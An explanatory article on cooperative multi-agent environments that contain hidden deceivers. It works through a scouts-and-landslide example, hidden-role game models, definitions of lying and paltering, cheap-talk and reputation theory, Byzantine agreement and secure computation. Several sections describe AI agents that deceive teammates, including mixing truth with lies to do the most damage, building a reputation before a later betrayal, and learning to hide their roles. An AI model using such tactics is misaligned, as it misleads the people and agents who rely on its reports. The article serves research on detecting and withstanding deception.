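# Cooperative multi-agent environments with communication and deceptive adversaries

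## What is a cooperative environment with deceivers in it?

A cooperative environment with deceivers is a simulated task in which several AI agents must pool what they know to succeed, while at least one participant sends messages to mislead the rest. An agent here is any program that observes something, chooses actions and collects a reward. It may be a small neural network that learns by trial and error or a large language model that follows instructions. Most of the agents form a team with one goal. Each team member sees only part of the situation (called partial observability), so they depend on one another's reports. A deceiver looks like any other team member. Researchers use these environments to train agents and to test them by comparing how a team does with and without a deceiver.

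The practical reason for building these environments is that AI agents increasingly act on claims from other agents whose reliability they cannot check. By August 2026, more than 150 organisations backed Agent2Agent, an open standard that lets agents from different companies find each other and hand over tasks, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). Such a standard specifies how a message travels, and a digital signature can verify who sent it, but neither establishes whether it is true. A lying agent with its own key "signs its own lie" (*PCM*, 2026), and every later agent may then rely on that lie. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) reports that agents accept claims from their peers without checking them. It also reports that an outside observer cannot tell a mistaken "not provided" from deliberate deception without going through the logs, which makes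 the problem hard to study in live systems. In a simulated task, the designer knows both the truth and which agent is lying. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five language-model agents fragments of a story about a moving object that together established its final location. When every agent was honest, a majority of the agents other than one key witness named the right place in 72.5% of runs, compared with 14.17% when the key witness lied. The models used little or no step-by-step reasoning, so they might do better with more.

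### Two roads and four scouts

A driver must reach a town by the north road or the south road and can see neither. Overnight, a landslide has come down on one of them. Each road has a near half and a far half, and the landslide is equally likely to be on any of these four stretches. Scouts A, B, C and D stand on four hills, and each can see one of the four stretches.

| Scout | Sees on the north road | Sees on the south road |
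|---|---|---|
| A | near half | near half |
| B | near half | far half |
| C | far half | near half |
| D | far half | far half |

Each of the four scouts sends the driver one message, all at the same time. A scout can report a landslide on one of its two stretches, or report that both are clear. If the driver takes the open road, the driver and the honest scouts score 1 point each; if the driver runs into the landslide, they score 0. Before the trip, a lottery makes one of the four scouts the deceiver, who scores 1 when the driver runs into the landslide and 0 otherwise. The driver and the honest scouts know that there is one deceiver, but not who it is.

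Wherever the landslide is, two scouts see it and two see only clear road. A scout who sees clear road has learned nothing useful to the driver, because the two stretches out of view belong to different roads. But any two honest scouts can work out where the landslide is by combining what they see. A driver who ignores the scouts and guesses scores half a point on average.

Now suppose the landslide is on the near half of the north road, and A, who can see it, reports a landslide on the near half of the south road instead. B reports the truth, and C and D report clear road. If B were the liar, A's report would be true, and C, who also watches the near half of the south road, would have to be lying too. There is only one deceiver, so it must be A. The same reasoning works against any lie a single scout can tell here. Any two positions of the landslide call for different reports from at least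 three of the four scouts, so when one report is false, any wrong position would require at least two liars. The driver can therefore score 1 every time by comparing the reports instead of acting on the first alarm.

### The formal model

Game theorists describe such a situation as a partially observable stochastic game: a game that moves from state to state, partly by chance, while each player sees only its own observations. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, write down a version with hidden roles. With a set of messages added, it reads

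$$\langle \mathcal{N}, \mathcal{Z}, \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{O}^i\}, \Omega, \{\mathcal{A}^i\}, \{\mathcal{M}^i\}, T, \{r^i\}, \gamma \rangle$$

- $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of agents, here the driver and four scouts.
- $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of possible role assignments. Chance picks one at the start and it stays fixed to the end. The example has four, one for each scout who might be the deceiver.
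- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states of the world, here the four positions of the landslide.
- $\mathcal{O}^i$ is what agent $i$ can observe, and $\Omega$ is the rule that turns a state into observations. The driver observes nothing.
- $\mathcal{A}^i$ is the set of things agent $i$ can do to the world. Only the driver can do anything, namely go north or go south.
- $\mathcal{M}^i$ is the set of messages agent $i$ can send, three for each scout.
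- $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and everyone's actions.
- $r^i$ is the reward of agent $i$. It is the same for all team members and, in the example, the reverse for the deceiver.
- $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It does no work in a trip with a single decision.

Each agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it has seen and heard, that maximises its expected total reward $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r^i_t]$. The driver's policy must specify a road for each of the $3^4 = 81$ possible combinations of reports.

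The message channel needs its own rules. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), the other agents see a message one time step after it is sent, and the message affects the world only through the agents who see it. The game also gives a small penalty for each message. Economists call messages cheap talk when sending them carries no penalty and nothing binds senders to what they say. The scouts' channel is also public, since everybody hears every message, and authenticated, since the driver knows who sent each one. Without authentication, A could send a second report in B's name.

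A hidden role is a private assignment to the team or to the deceivers. If every agent belongs to the team, the model reduces to the standard one for pure teamwork, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) starts from pure teamwork and adds hidden roles. Each agent is secretly given a type at the start of an episode (0 for cooperative, 1 for adversary), and the agents revise their beliefs about each other's types as they play. The adversary in this paper takes over an agent's actions but not its messages, but the structure is the same.

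*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies games like the parlour game Mafia (also known as Werewolf), in which the team is the majority but does not know who is who, while the adversaries know each other. It evaluates a team's strategy by how well the strategy does against adversaries who know it and make the best reply to it. This standard is deliberately pessimistic, because if the adversaries had to settle on their strategy first, the team could agree on a password that the adversaries did not know, ask for it in the first round, and identify them all. For the driver, the standard means assuming that the deceiver knows exactly how the driver weighs reports.

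### False messages, lies and deception

A false message is one whose content is untrue, whatever its sender meant by it. Whether a message is a lie depends on the sender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, on which to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. A lie can therefore turn out to be true by accident, and it remains a lie even if nobody believes it. Deception, however, has to succeed, so a scout whose lie the driver sees through has lied to the driver but not deceived them.

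Talk of belief and intention is awkward when the sender is a program. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, get round this by defining both through behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true and would have acted differently had it known it to be false. An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, so that it would have done something else had the effect already been in place. A sender then deceives a receiver about a proposition when three conditions hold:

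1. the sender intends to bring about the receiver's decision;
2. the receiver believes the proposition, and it is false;
3. the sender does not believe it.

Suppose A falsely reports a landslide on the south road, and a trusting driver goes north. The driver has a false belief, because they act as though the south road were impassable and would have gone south if they had known the report was false. A does not share that belief. A sent the report to get the driver onto the north road, and if the driver had been going north anyway, telling the truth would have served A just as well.

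The definition has drawbacks, some of which Ward and colleagues acknowledge. Behaviour may not reveal what an agent believes or intends, and an all-or-nothing definition ignores degrees of belief. The definition also has an odd consequence for experiments, because it excludes a simple script that always reports the opposite of what it sees. The script would send the same message whatever the driver was about to do, so by the test above it intends nothing and deceives nobody, even when its reports send drivers into the rubble. It is still convenient to call such a script a deceiver, since somebody wrote it to mislead and the driver's problem is no easier.

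A message can deceive without being false. Suppose for a moment that the scouts can talk freely and the landslide is on the far half of the south road. The deceiver, B, says, "A repair crew drove up the north road this morning." This is true, but B knows the crew was on its way to repaint a signpost. The driver concludes that the landslide is on the north road and goes south. Philosophers call this a palter, a truthful statement that a speaker uses to imply a falsehood. It meets all three of the conditions above, none of which requires the message to be false, so a driver who could check every sentence against the facts could still be deceived.

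Honest messages can be false. On a hazy morning, D may mistake a shadow for rubble and report a landslide that is not there. D believes the report, so the third condition fails and this is not deception, but the driver may still end up on the wrong road. The driver cannot tell from one wrong report whether D was mistaken or lying. Language-model agents are prone to such errors. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had no intent to deceive, some of which had read a misleading passage. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by between 0.12 and 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1.

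### Noise, open rivals and bargaining

Plenty of research on agent teams deals with honest senders and unreliable channels. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026), for instance, studies teams that lose many of their messages in transit while every agent pursues the same reward. Noise can also cause false beliefs. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a submarine honestly signals a minefield's position to another, which is misled because the message arrives garbled. But random noise doesn't depend on what the receiver is about to do, and repeating the message helps. Repetition doesn't help against a deceiver, who will repeat the lie and will have chosen the one that does the most damage.

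This also differs from ordinary competition, such as chess, where everybody knows who is on which side. The example is difficult only because the driver doesn't know which scout to ignore. If the driver knew that A was the deceiver, the driver would ignore A, and any two of the other scouts would be enough to settle the matter. Ignoring all four scouts wouldn't help, since three of them are honest and the driver would have to guess without them.

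In a negotiation, such as one between a buyer and a seller, each side has its own interests and expects the same of the other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. The driver shares a goal with three of the scouts but not with the fourth, and cannot tell which scout is which. Some games fall between this case and negotiation. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) describes one in which a sender sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and a receiver has to guess it. The sender gains when the guess is right, but in one round out of ten, on average, it can gain more from one particular wrong guess. It therefore behaves like a team member in most rounds and like a deceiver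 when a wrong guess would benefit it more, and the receiver still does best to follow its reports.

### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the capacity to represent what another agent knows, believes or wants, and to act on that representation. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in work on chimpanzees. Its order is the depth of nesting. A driver who thinks "A believes that the landslide is on the north road" is using first-order theory of mind, and one who thinks "A believes that I believe it is on the north road" is using second-order. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) defines a zero-order agent as one that treats its partner as part of the environment. An agent of any higher order in this scheme assumes that its partner reasons exactly one order below it. Sane and colleagues train second-order agents. Each estimates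 what the others believe about its role and learns to hide or reveal that role, depending on which brings more reward.

The check that exposed A needs no theory of mind, because it only counts contradictions. It would work just as well for a driver who thought the scouts were four gauges, one of them faulty. But if only A's report gets through, the driver has nothing to compare it with and has to consider what A saw, what A wants, and whether A expects the driver to believe it.

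## When is a message from a possible liar worth believing?

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how far to trust a single sender, mostly with advisers, sellers and spies in mind. In the simplest case, the sender wants something slightly different from what the receiver wants but is not a deceiver.

### Vague messages and empty ones

Suppose a scout knows how deep the mud is on the road ahead, a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The driver wants a level of caution equal to $\theta$, but the scout, who will have to help dig the car out, prefers slightly more, $\theta + b$. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the driver's choice and their own ideal. If $b$ is 0.1 and the driver believes every report, a scout who sees 0.3 will report 0.4. A driver who knows this subtracts 0.1, so the scout adds more, and the driver can no longer learn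 the depth from exact figures.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed what survives. In every equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone), the sender divides the range into intervals and reports, in effect, only which interval contains the truth. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course on game theory, derives the boundaries for preferences like these. A scout who sees a value exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring reports, which gives

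$$\theta_{n+1} = 2\theta_n - \theta_{n-1} + 4b.$$

With $b = 0.1$, the scout can send at most two different reports, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The driver responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65, and a scout who sees exactly 0.3 would like the driver to choose 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. The lower interval is narrower because a scout with a reason to exaggerate is more believable when reporting shallow mud. At $b = 0.05$, three reports are possible. When $b$ is 0.25 or more, the scout cannot convey anything.

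Even when the scout and the driver want exactly the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which messages convey no information. The driver ignores every message, so the scout may as well choose its messages at random, which makes the driver right to ignore them. Game theorists call this babbling, and Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, notes that such an equilibrium exists in every model of cheap talk. When sender and receiver have directly opposite interests, every equilibrium gives both of them the same payoffs as babbling. This is because, as the essay *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* explains, if the receiver could use any link between the signals and the world, the sender would gain by changing its signals to break that link. Deceivers therefore have influence only because the driver might be listening to an honest scout.

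*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) instead models a sender who faces a penalty that grows with the size of the lie, as it might in a tax audit. Senders then almost always exaggerate and receivers discount their reports, so a sender who told the truth would leave the receiver with too low an estimate. As the penalty rises, the reports approach the truth. The designer of an environment could make messages more truthful by penalizing false ones, but the environment would then no longer test how a team copes with cheap talk.

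### The belief rule

Now let the sender be honest with probability $q$, and otherwise a deceiver who lies at rate $l$. An honest sender's report is always true, and a deceiver's is true with probability $1-l$, so the chance that a report is true is

$$p = q + (1-q)(1-l) = 1 - (1-q)\,l.$$

The driver also has a guess of their own, based on the map and the weather, which is right with probability $a$. If the guess and the report name the same road, there is nothing to decide. If they differ, exactly one of them is right. Provided that the errors are independent, the odds in favour of the report are $p(1-a)$ to $(1-p)a$, and these favour the report exactly when $p > a$. The driver should therefore follow the report only if

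$$1-(1-q)\,l > a, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad l < \frac{1-a}{1-q}.$$

Take $q = 0.6$ and $a = 0.7$. The limit on $l$ is then $0.3/0.4$, or 75%.

| How often the deceiver lies | Chance that a report is true | The driver's best response | How often the deceiver gets the driver onto the blocked road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | ignore it | 30% |
| 80% | 0.68 | ignore it | 30% |
| 74% | 0.704 | follow it | 74% |
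| 50% | 0.80 | follow it | 50% |

A deceiver who tells the truth on about a quarter of its trips does more than twice as much damage as one who always lies, because a driver faced with constant lies falls back on a guess that is wrong only 30% of the time. Mixing in some truth also cancels almost all of the honest scouts' contribution. Although six scouts in ten never lie, a driver who follows the scouts' reports is right 70.4% of the time, compared with 70% for a driver who never asks.

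This is why a capable deceiver mostly mixes truth with lies, but the argument depends on the driver having a decent alternative. If $a$ is below $q$, the deceiver can lie every time and the driver should still follow the report. In an example from a commenter on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, someone asks a witness where to find an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west. Two thirds of witnesses point the right way, and the rest always point the opposite way. The searcher should follow the report, because it is right two times in three and a guess is right only one time in four. As a result, a third of searchers walk directly away from the object. However, a deceiver who lies too consistently can become useful. If only 20% of scouts were honest and the rest always lied, the driver could take the road that the scout warned against and be right 80% of the time.

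The rule also takes the rate $l$ as given, but a deceiver may not be able to keep to it. On a single trip, a deceiver does best to lie if the driver will follow its report. A driver who realizes this will expect every deceiver to lie, put the chance of truth at 0.6 and ignore the report. A scripted deceiver can keep to the rate because its author fixed it in advance. Economists call the study of senders who can commit in this way Bayesian persuasion. For other senders, repeated interaction can partly substitute for commitment. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) models a patient sender who meets a series of receivers, none of whom knows how much the sender dislikes lying. If the receivers think this dislike might be nearly as large as the gain from a lie, the sender's best equilibrium payoff comes close to what it could get with commitment.

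### Friends, enemies and good records

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) gives the standard account of how trust develops over time. The receiver doesn't know whether the sender is a friend, who shares the receiver's interests and tells the truth, or an enemy, whose interests are the opposite. They meet repeatedly, with stakes that may vary, and the receiver finds out after each decision whether the report was true. One lie therefore permanently exposes an enemy. Until then, the enemy earns trust by sending accurate and valuable information, and it lies when the stakes are high enough to be worth losing all later influence.

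Suppose the driver faces the same problem on two days, with the same numbers as before, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be what the enemy gains from a wreck on each day. On the second day the enemy has no further use for a reputation, so it lies, and the driver follows the report only if their trust in the scout has reached 0.7. On the first day, a successful lie gains the enemy $s_1$, but the driver then ignores the scout on the second day and goes wrong only 30% of the time, for a total of $s_1 + 0.3s_2$. A true report gains the enemy nothing on the first day and at most $s_2$ on the second. The enemy therefore does better by lying on the first day if $s_1$ is more than $0.7s_2$.

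When the first day matters less than that, the enemy still can't simply tell the truth. If every enemy did so, a true report would be no evidence of friendship, and trust would stay at 0.6, too low to exploit. In equilibrium the enemy lies on the first day with probability $5/14$, about 36%. A true report then raises the driver's trust to

$$\frac{0.6}{1 - 0.4 \times 5/14} = 0.7,$$

which is just enough. When the first day matters more, the enemy's rate of lying jumps to 75%, the highest at which the driver is still willing to listen.

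A possible liar has reason to behave well for longer when the relationship is longer. In *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) analyze an example that involves actions instead of messages. A board fills a post five times and can choose either a dull candidate, worth 0.5 to it each term, or an efficient one, worth 1 if loyal and 0 if they follow their own agenda. The board gives the efficient candidate a one-in-three chance of being loyal, so for a single term it would choose the dull one. Over five terms, there is an equilibrium in which it appoints the efficient candidate for the first four. A disloyal candidate behaves perfectly for three terms, tosses a coin in the fourth to decide whether to betray the board, and betrays it in the fifth if not yet exposed. With $t$ terms left, the board needs only a probability of loyalty above $(1/2)^t$ to make the appointment, which is 1 in 32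 at the start. The board also benefits from the disloyal candidate's early terms, since a traitor who is waiting to betray it does the same good work as a loyal employee. By the same logic, a team that expels a scout on slight suspicion may lose a lot of accurate information, even if the suspicion is correct.

A true report multiplies the odds that its sender is honest by $1/(1-l)$, where $l$ is the chance that a deceiver would have lied on that occasion. If a deceiver had no reason to lie, $l$ is zero and the report is no evidence of honesty. Fifty accurate reports about trivial matters can therefore leave the receiver no surer that the sender is honest, although a reputation score that counts the share of true reports would be perfect. A better score gives most weight to occasions when a deceiver would have gained by lying. Even that score only describes past behavior, and an enemy may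 have told the truth so far to make a later lie believable. A deceiver can also mislead by staying silent. In a model by Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), a spy holds back secret information to appear ignorant, so that the target acts more openly on its own information.

One remedy is to limit what depends on any single report and raise the stakes gradually. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, find that this is the best arrangement when the possible conflict of interest is large and initial trust is low. The greater the conflict, the smaller the stakes at the start and the faster they grow. In their model the suspect party is the receiver, who might misuse honest information, so the result applies to lying scouts only by analogy. Rising stakes also mean that a deceiver who waits can do the most harm at the end.

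Tracking reputations can also discourage honest senders from telling the truth. Morris studies an adviser who may be good or may be biased towards one answer whatever the facts. Giving that answer lowers the adviser's reputation even when it turns out to be correct, because biased advisers give it more often. A good adviser who wants people to listen in future therefore has a reason to withhold it, and if the adviser cares enough about the future, the messages convey no information. For example, if everyone knows that some scouts take money from an inn on the north road, an honest scout who sees that the road is clear may hesitate to say so. People seem to make sacrifices of this kind. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) found that leaders in an experiment on joint investments protected their credibility by not recommending investments that might have been profitable.

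In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) study when a firm benefits from a record of keeping its word. The firm tells each new customer what quality it will deliver. An honest firm always does what it announced, while an opportunistic firm does as it likes, and later customers see only whether the firm kept its word. Customers' suspicion can prevent an honest firm from benefiting from its honesty. If they take a promise of high quality as a sign of opportunism, honest firms stop making the promise, so customers never learn that their suspicion was wrong, and the firm earns nothing.

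The deadlock breaks if, with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the firm can deliver only high quality, and with the same probability only low quality. Honest firms must then sometimes make each announcement, so neither announcement can ruin them. If high quality is cheap to produce in a share $g$ of periods, a patient firm earns at least $(1-\varepsilon)g - 7\varepsilon(1-g)$ in every equilibrium. With $g = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 0.46 out of a possible 0.5. Fudenberg and colleagues extend the result to firms that report on quality they have already observed, which is closer to what a scout does. The designer of an environment can apply this result by making sure that honest agents sometimes have to send every kind of message, including the kind that deceivers favour. The landslide example meets this condition because the landslide's location is random.

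### Two witnesses and three

So far, the driver has had only one source and has learned of a lie only after acting on it. A second source can expose a lie beforehand. Suppose two scouts can each see which road is open, and at most one of them is a deceiver. If they agree, the report is true, because at least one of them is honest. If they disagree, one is lying, but the driver can't tell which. Each is equally likely to be right, so the driver does better to fall back on the guess that is right 70% of the time. The deceiver can deprive the driver of the honest scout's help by contradicting it on every trip, but it can't make the driver do worse than they would alone.

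With three such scouts and at most one deceiver, at least two reports are true and therefore agree. The driver follows the reports that agree, so a lie does no damage. If the third report differs, its sender is the liar, and the driver can ignore that scout from then on. The earlier example needed a fourth scout only because none of its scouts could see the whole of either road.

The argument assumes that honest scouts see accurately. Suppose instead that each of the two honest scouts is right 90% of the time, independently of the other, and that the deceiver always lies. The majority is right only when both honest scouts are, which happens 81% of the time, so following it is worse than listening to one honest scout alone. In another 18% of cases, one honest scout makes a mistake and agrees with the deceiver, so a driver who expels whoever is outvoted expels the only scout who reported correctly.

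Mistakes also undermine a cruder way of using two sources. Wolitzky describes a scheme, nicknamed "shooting the senders", in which the receiver responds to any disagreement with an action that every sender dislikes, so no sender gains by lying. But the scheme punishes honest senders whenever one of them misreads the situation, and even a tiny chance of such errors can prevent it from securing honest reports. It would also be of little use to the driver, whose harshest response to a contradiction is to turn back, which a deceiver who wants the team to fail would welcome.

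In a more robust scheme, which Wolitzky credits to Battaglini, the receiver asks each sender only about matters in which that sender has no stake. Two advisers with different biases can together reveal everything if the decision has at least two dimensions and no limits on the possible states prevent it. The scheme works better with biased experts than with saboteurs, because a saboteur has a stake in anything that helps the team succeed.

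Three witnesses are also too few if there are two deceivers. With only two roads, any false report names the same wrong road, so two liars outvote the honest scout without coordinating, and the driver blames the honest scout. With more roads, two liars who had not coordinated might name different ones, leaving the driver with three conflicting reports and no majority, but colluding liars can still agree on the same wrong road. An honest scout can also accidentally give a lone deceiver a second vote, for example by asking what the deceiver saw and passing on the answer as their own observation. Larger teams can tolerate more deceivers, but how many depends on the protocol.

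## How many deceivers can a team withstand, and by what protocol?

When one driver hears every scout, and every honest scout can see which road is open, $2k+1$ scouts are enough to withstand $k$ deceivers, because the honest scouts always form a majority. But suppose several drivers in a convoy must all take the same road, and each scout radios each driver separately. A deceiver can tell one driver that the north road is blocked and another that the south road is. The two drivers may then take different roads, even if both count the reports correctly. Computer scientists use the term Byzantine agent for a participant that may behave in any way, including telling different receivers different things. To withstand such agents, a team needs a protocol, a shared rule for who sends what to whom and how receivers use the messages.

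### The Byzantine generals

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined an army camped around an enemy city. Its generals communicate only by messenger and must settle on a common plan, but some of them are traitors. The practical concern was computers with faulty parts that send conflicting information to the other parts. The paper reduces the problem to a commander who sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to a number of lieutenants. A solution must meet two conditions:

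1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

The generals can take turns as commander, each sending what they have observed. All the loyal ones then have the same list of observations and can apply the same rule to it, such as a majority vote. In the convoy, a scout who reports is the commander and the drivers are the lieutenants.

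With three generals, a single traitor makes this impossible. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 that the commander said "retreat". If the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is lying, the second condition requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. But the commander may instead be a traitor who sent the two lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages either way, so he has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, a Lieutenant 2 who received "retreat" has to retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat, which breaks the first condition. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this often go wrong, and refer readers to a rigorous proof in their earlier paper. They also show that approximate agreement is impossible here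 too, since three generals with one traitor cannot even guarantee that the loyal ones will attack within ten minutes of each other.

A fourth general makes the problem solvable. The protocol takes two rounds. First, the commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants. Next, each lieutenant tells the other two what order they received. Each lieutenant then has three values, one from the commander and two from colleagues, and obeys the majority. A missing message counts as "retreat".

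Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, and Lieutenant 3 is the traitor. The messages run as follows:

1. The commander sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1, 2 and 3.
2. Lieutenant 1 reports "attack" to 2 and 3.
3. Lieutenant 2 reports "attack" to 1 and 3.
4. Lieutenant 3 reports "retreat" to 1 and 2.

Lieutenants 1 and 2 each have two "attack" values and one "retreat", so they follow the majority and attack, as the commander ordered. Lieutenant 3 could have sent each of them a different value, but the majority would still have been "attack" for both.

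If the commander is the traitor, the three lieutenants are all loyal and accurately relay the orders they received. In this example, the commander sent "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 3 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2.

| | Order from the commander | Reports from the other two | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 1 | attack | retreat (from 2), attack (from 3) | attack |
| Lieutenant 2 | retreat | attack (from 1), attack (from 3) | attack |
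| Lieutenant 3 | attack | attack (from 1), retreat (from 2) | attack |

All three hold the same set of values, so they reach the same decision whatever the commander sent.

In general, a team that relies on messages like these needs at least $3m+1$ generals to withstand $m$ traitors. To see why $3m$ are too few, suppose a protocol worked for $3m$ generals. Three generals could then run it by each simulating $m$ of the $3m$. A single traitor among the three would control only $m$ simulated generals, which the protocol can withstand, so three generals could withstand one traitor, which is impossible with these messages.

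The protocol for four generals extends by repetition to $3m+1$ generals with $m$ traitors. Each lieutenant passes on the order by acting as commander in a smaller copy of the protocol, so the generals also compare reports of what others heard. This takes $m+1$ rounds, the minimum for any solution. The number of messages grows quickly, from 9 for one traitor among four generals to 156 for two among seven and 3,609 for three among ten, although the generals can bundle many of these together.

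The protocol also requires that every message arrive intact, that the receiver know who sent it, and that the receiver notice when an expected message fails to arrive. To notice a missing message, the generals need deadlines and roughly synchronised clocks. The protocol further assumes that loyal generals follow it without mistakes, which is far from certain when the generals are language models.

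### What signatures change

The three generals fail because Lieutenant 1 can't check what the commander told Lieutenant 2. Signed messages solve this if nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message unnoticed, and anyone can verify a signature. Suppose the commander is the traitor and signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other. When the lieutenants show each other their orders, they know the commander is the traitor, because only the commander could have signed both. They then follow a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating when orders conflict. If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor instead and the commander orders an attack, Lieutenant 2 can't forge a signed "retreat" order, so Lieutenant 1 sees only the real one.

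With signatures, the generals can reach agreement despite any number of traitors. Signatures also allow a sparser network. With the minimum of $3m+1$ generals, the unsigned protocol needs a direct line between every pair, while the signed one works whenever chains of loyal generals connect all the loyal generals. A deceiver could still resend yesterday's signed report that the north road is clear, so each message needs a serial number.

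Even so, a deceptive scout can sign the same lie for every driver. The whole convoy then takes the blocked road together, which still satisfies both of the generals' conditions. The convoy still needs enough honest scouts to outvote the deceivers, and an agreement protocol so that every driver counts the same votes. A public channel works as well as the protocol, because every driver hears the same report.

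### A mediator whom everyone can trust

Agreeing on what everyone said is enough for a team whose only problem is to pool its reports. Many games with hidden roles also require team members to act on information that the deceivers must not learn. Carminati and colleagues ask how well a team can do in any game of this kind. They split each player into two, one who plays if the lottery assigns that player to the team and one who plays if it assigns them to the deceivers. The other players see only the shared name. Everyone in the new game has a fixed side, and the value of the game to the team is

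$$\sup_{M,R}\ \max_{x}\ \min_{y}\ u(x,y).$$

Here $x$ is the team's joint strategy, $y$ is the deceivers' reply to it, and $u$ is the team's expected score. $M$ is the number of different messages a player can choose from each time it sends one, and $R$ is the number of rounds of communication between moves. The team may choose both, so the formula gives the best score the team can approach by communicating more. A strategy that achieves this value, or comes as close to it as desired, is a hidden-role equilibrium. An ordinary equilibrium would be too weak a standard, because it allows a poor convention that the team's members could improve only by changing it together.

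Private messages can raise the value considerably. In one of the paper's examples, played here with five players, everyone chooses heads or tails at the same time. One player is secretly a deceiver, and the team wins only if all five choices match. If everyone chooses at random, the team wins one time in sixteen. Talking in public doesn't help, because the deceiver hears it and chooses the side less likely to match.

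Now add a mediator, a player whom everyone knows to be on the team. The mediator can privately recommend a side to each player, and does so as follows. There are twelve ways to set five coins so that at most one differs from the rest. The mediator picks one of these at random and tells each player only their own side. Suppose the deceiver hears "heads". Six equally likely possibilities remain:

- All five players heard "heads", and the deceiver can stop the team by choosing tails.
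- The other four all heard "tails", and the deceiver can stop the team by choosing heads.
- One of the other four heard "tails" and the remaining three heard "heads". This can happen in four ways, and in all of them the team has already lost.

The deceiver can't guard against both of the first two possibilities, so the team wins one time in six whatever the deceiver does. Carminati and colleagues prove that no strategy does better. The mediator makes the team lose two thirds of the time to keep the deceiver unsure which choice would spoil a match.

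When a mediator exists, no protocol serves the team better than one in which each team member privately tells the mediator the truth, the mediator privately recommends an action to everyone, and team members follow the recommendations. The mediator could simulate any more complicated exchange of messages using the players' reports, then recommend the resulting actions. Deceivers may lie to the mediator, but only with reports that an honest player could have sent, since any other report would expose them. The problem is therefore a game between two players, the mediator and an adversary who controls all the deceivers, and fast methods for solving such games already exist.

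The driver in the landslide example is a mediator of this kind, because everyone knows which side the driver is on and each scout can report to the driver directly. An environment with one trusted receiver therefore avoids much of the difficulty of hidden roles. The difficulty returns when any participant could be a deceiver and nobody can collect the reports.

### Simulating the mediator

A team without a mediator can simulate one by secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods that let a group compute a result from its members' private information without revealing that information. The basic tool is secret sharing. Suppose one of three players wants to hide the number 3. The player picks a random slope, say 4, and computes the height of the line $3+4x$ at $x = 1$, 2 and 3, taking the remainder after division by 11, so that 11 becomes 0 and 15 becomes 4. The heights are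 7, 0 and 4, and each player keeps one as a share. A single share reveals nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret from 0 to 10, some slope would produce that share. Any two shares determine the line and therefore its height at $x=0$, which is the secret.

Players can also calculate with numbers they can't see. If a second player hides the number 5 with a slope of 2, the shares are 7, 9 and 0. Each player adds their two shares, which gives 3, 9 and 4. These are shares of 8, the sum of the two secrets. Multiplying two hidden numbers requires more messages between the players. Any computation can be built from additions and multiplications, so the players can work through the mediator's whole calculation one operation at a time, as *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes. At the end, each player receives only the recommendation meant for them. The mediator's memory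 stays divided into shares until the next move.

A deceiver may hand in a false share. With three players, the false point doesn't lie on a line with the other two, so everyone notices the error, but nobody can tell which of the three points is wrong. With four players, the three true points still lie on one line, so the players can tell that the fourth is false. The generals likewise need at least four participants to withstand one traitor. According to *Information-theoretic security without an honest majority* (2007), two groups of researchers showed in 1988 that players with private channels can securely compute every function if and only if fewer than a third of them are corrupt. A year later, Tal Rabin and Michael Ben-Or raised the limit to one half by adding a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone hears the same message.

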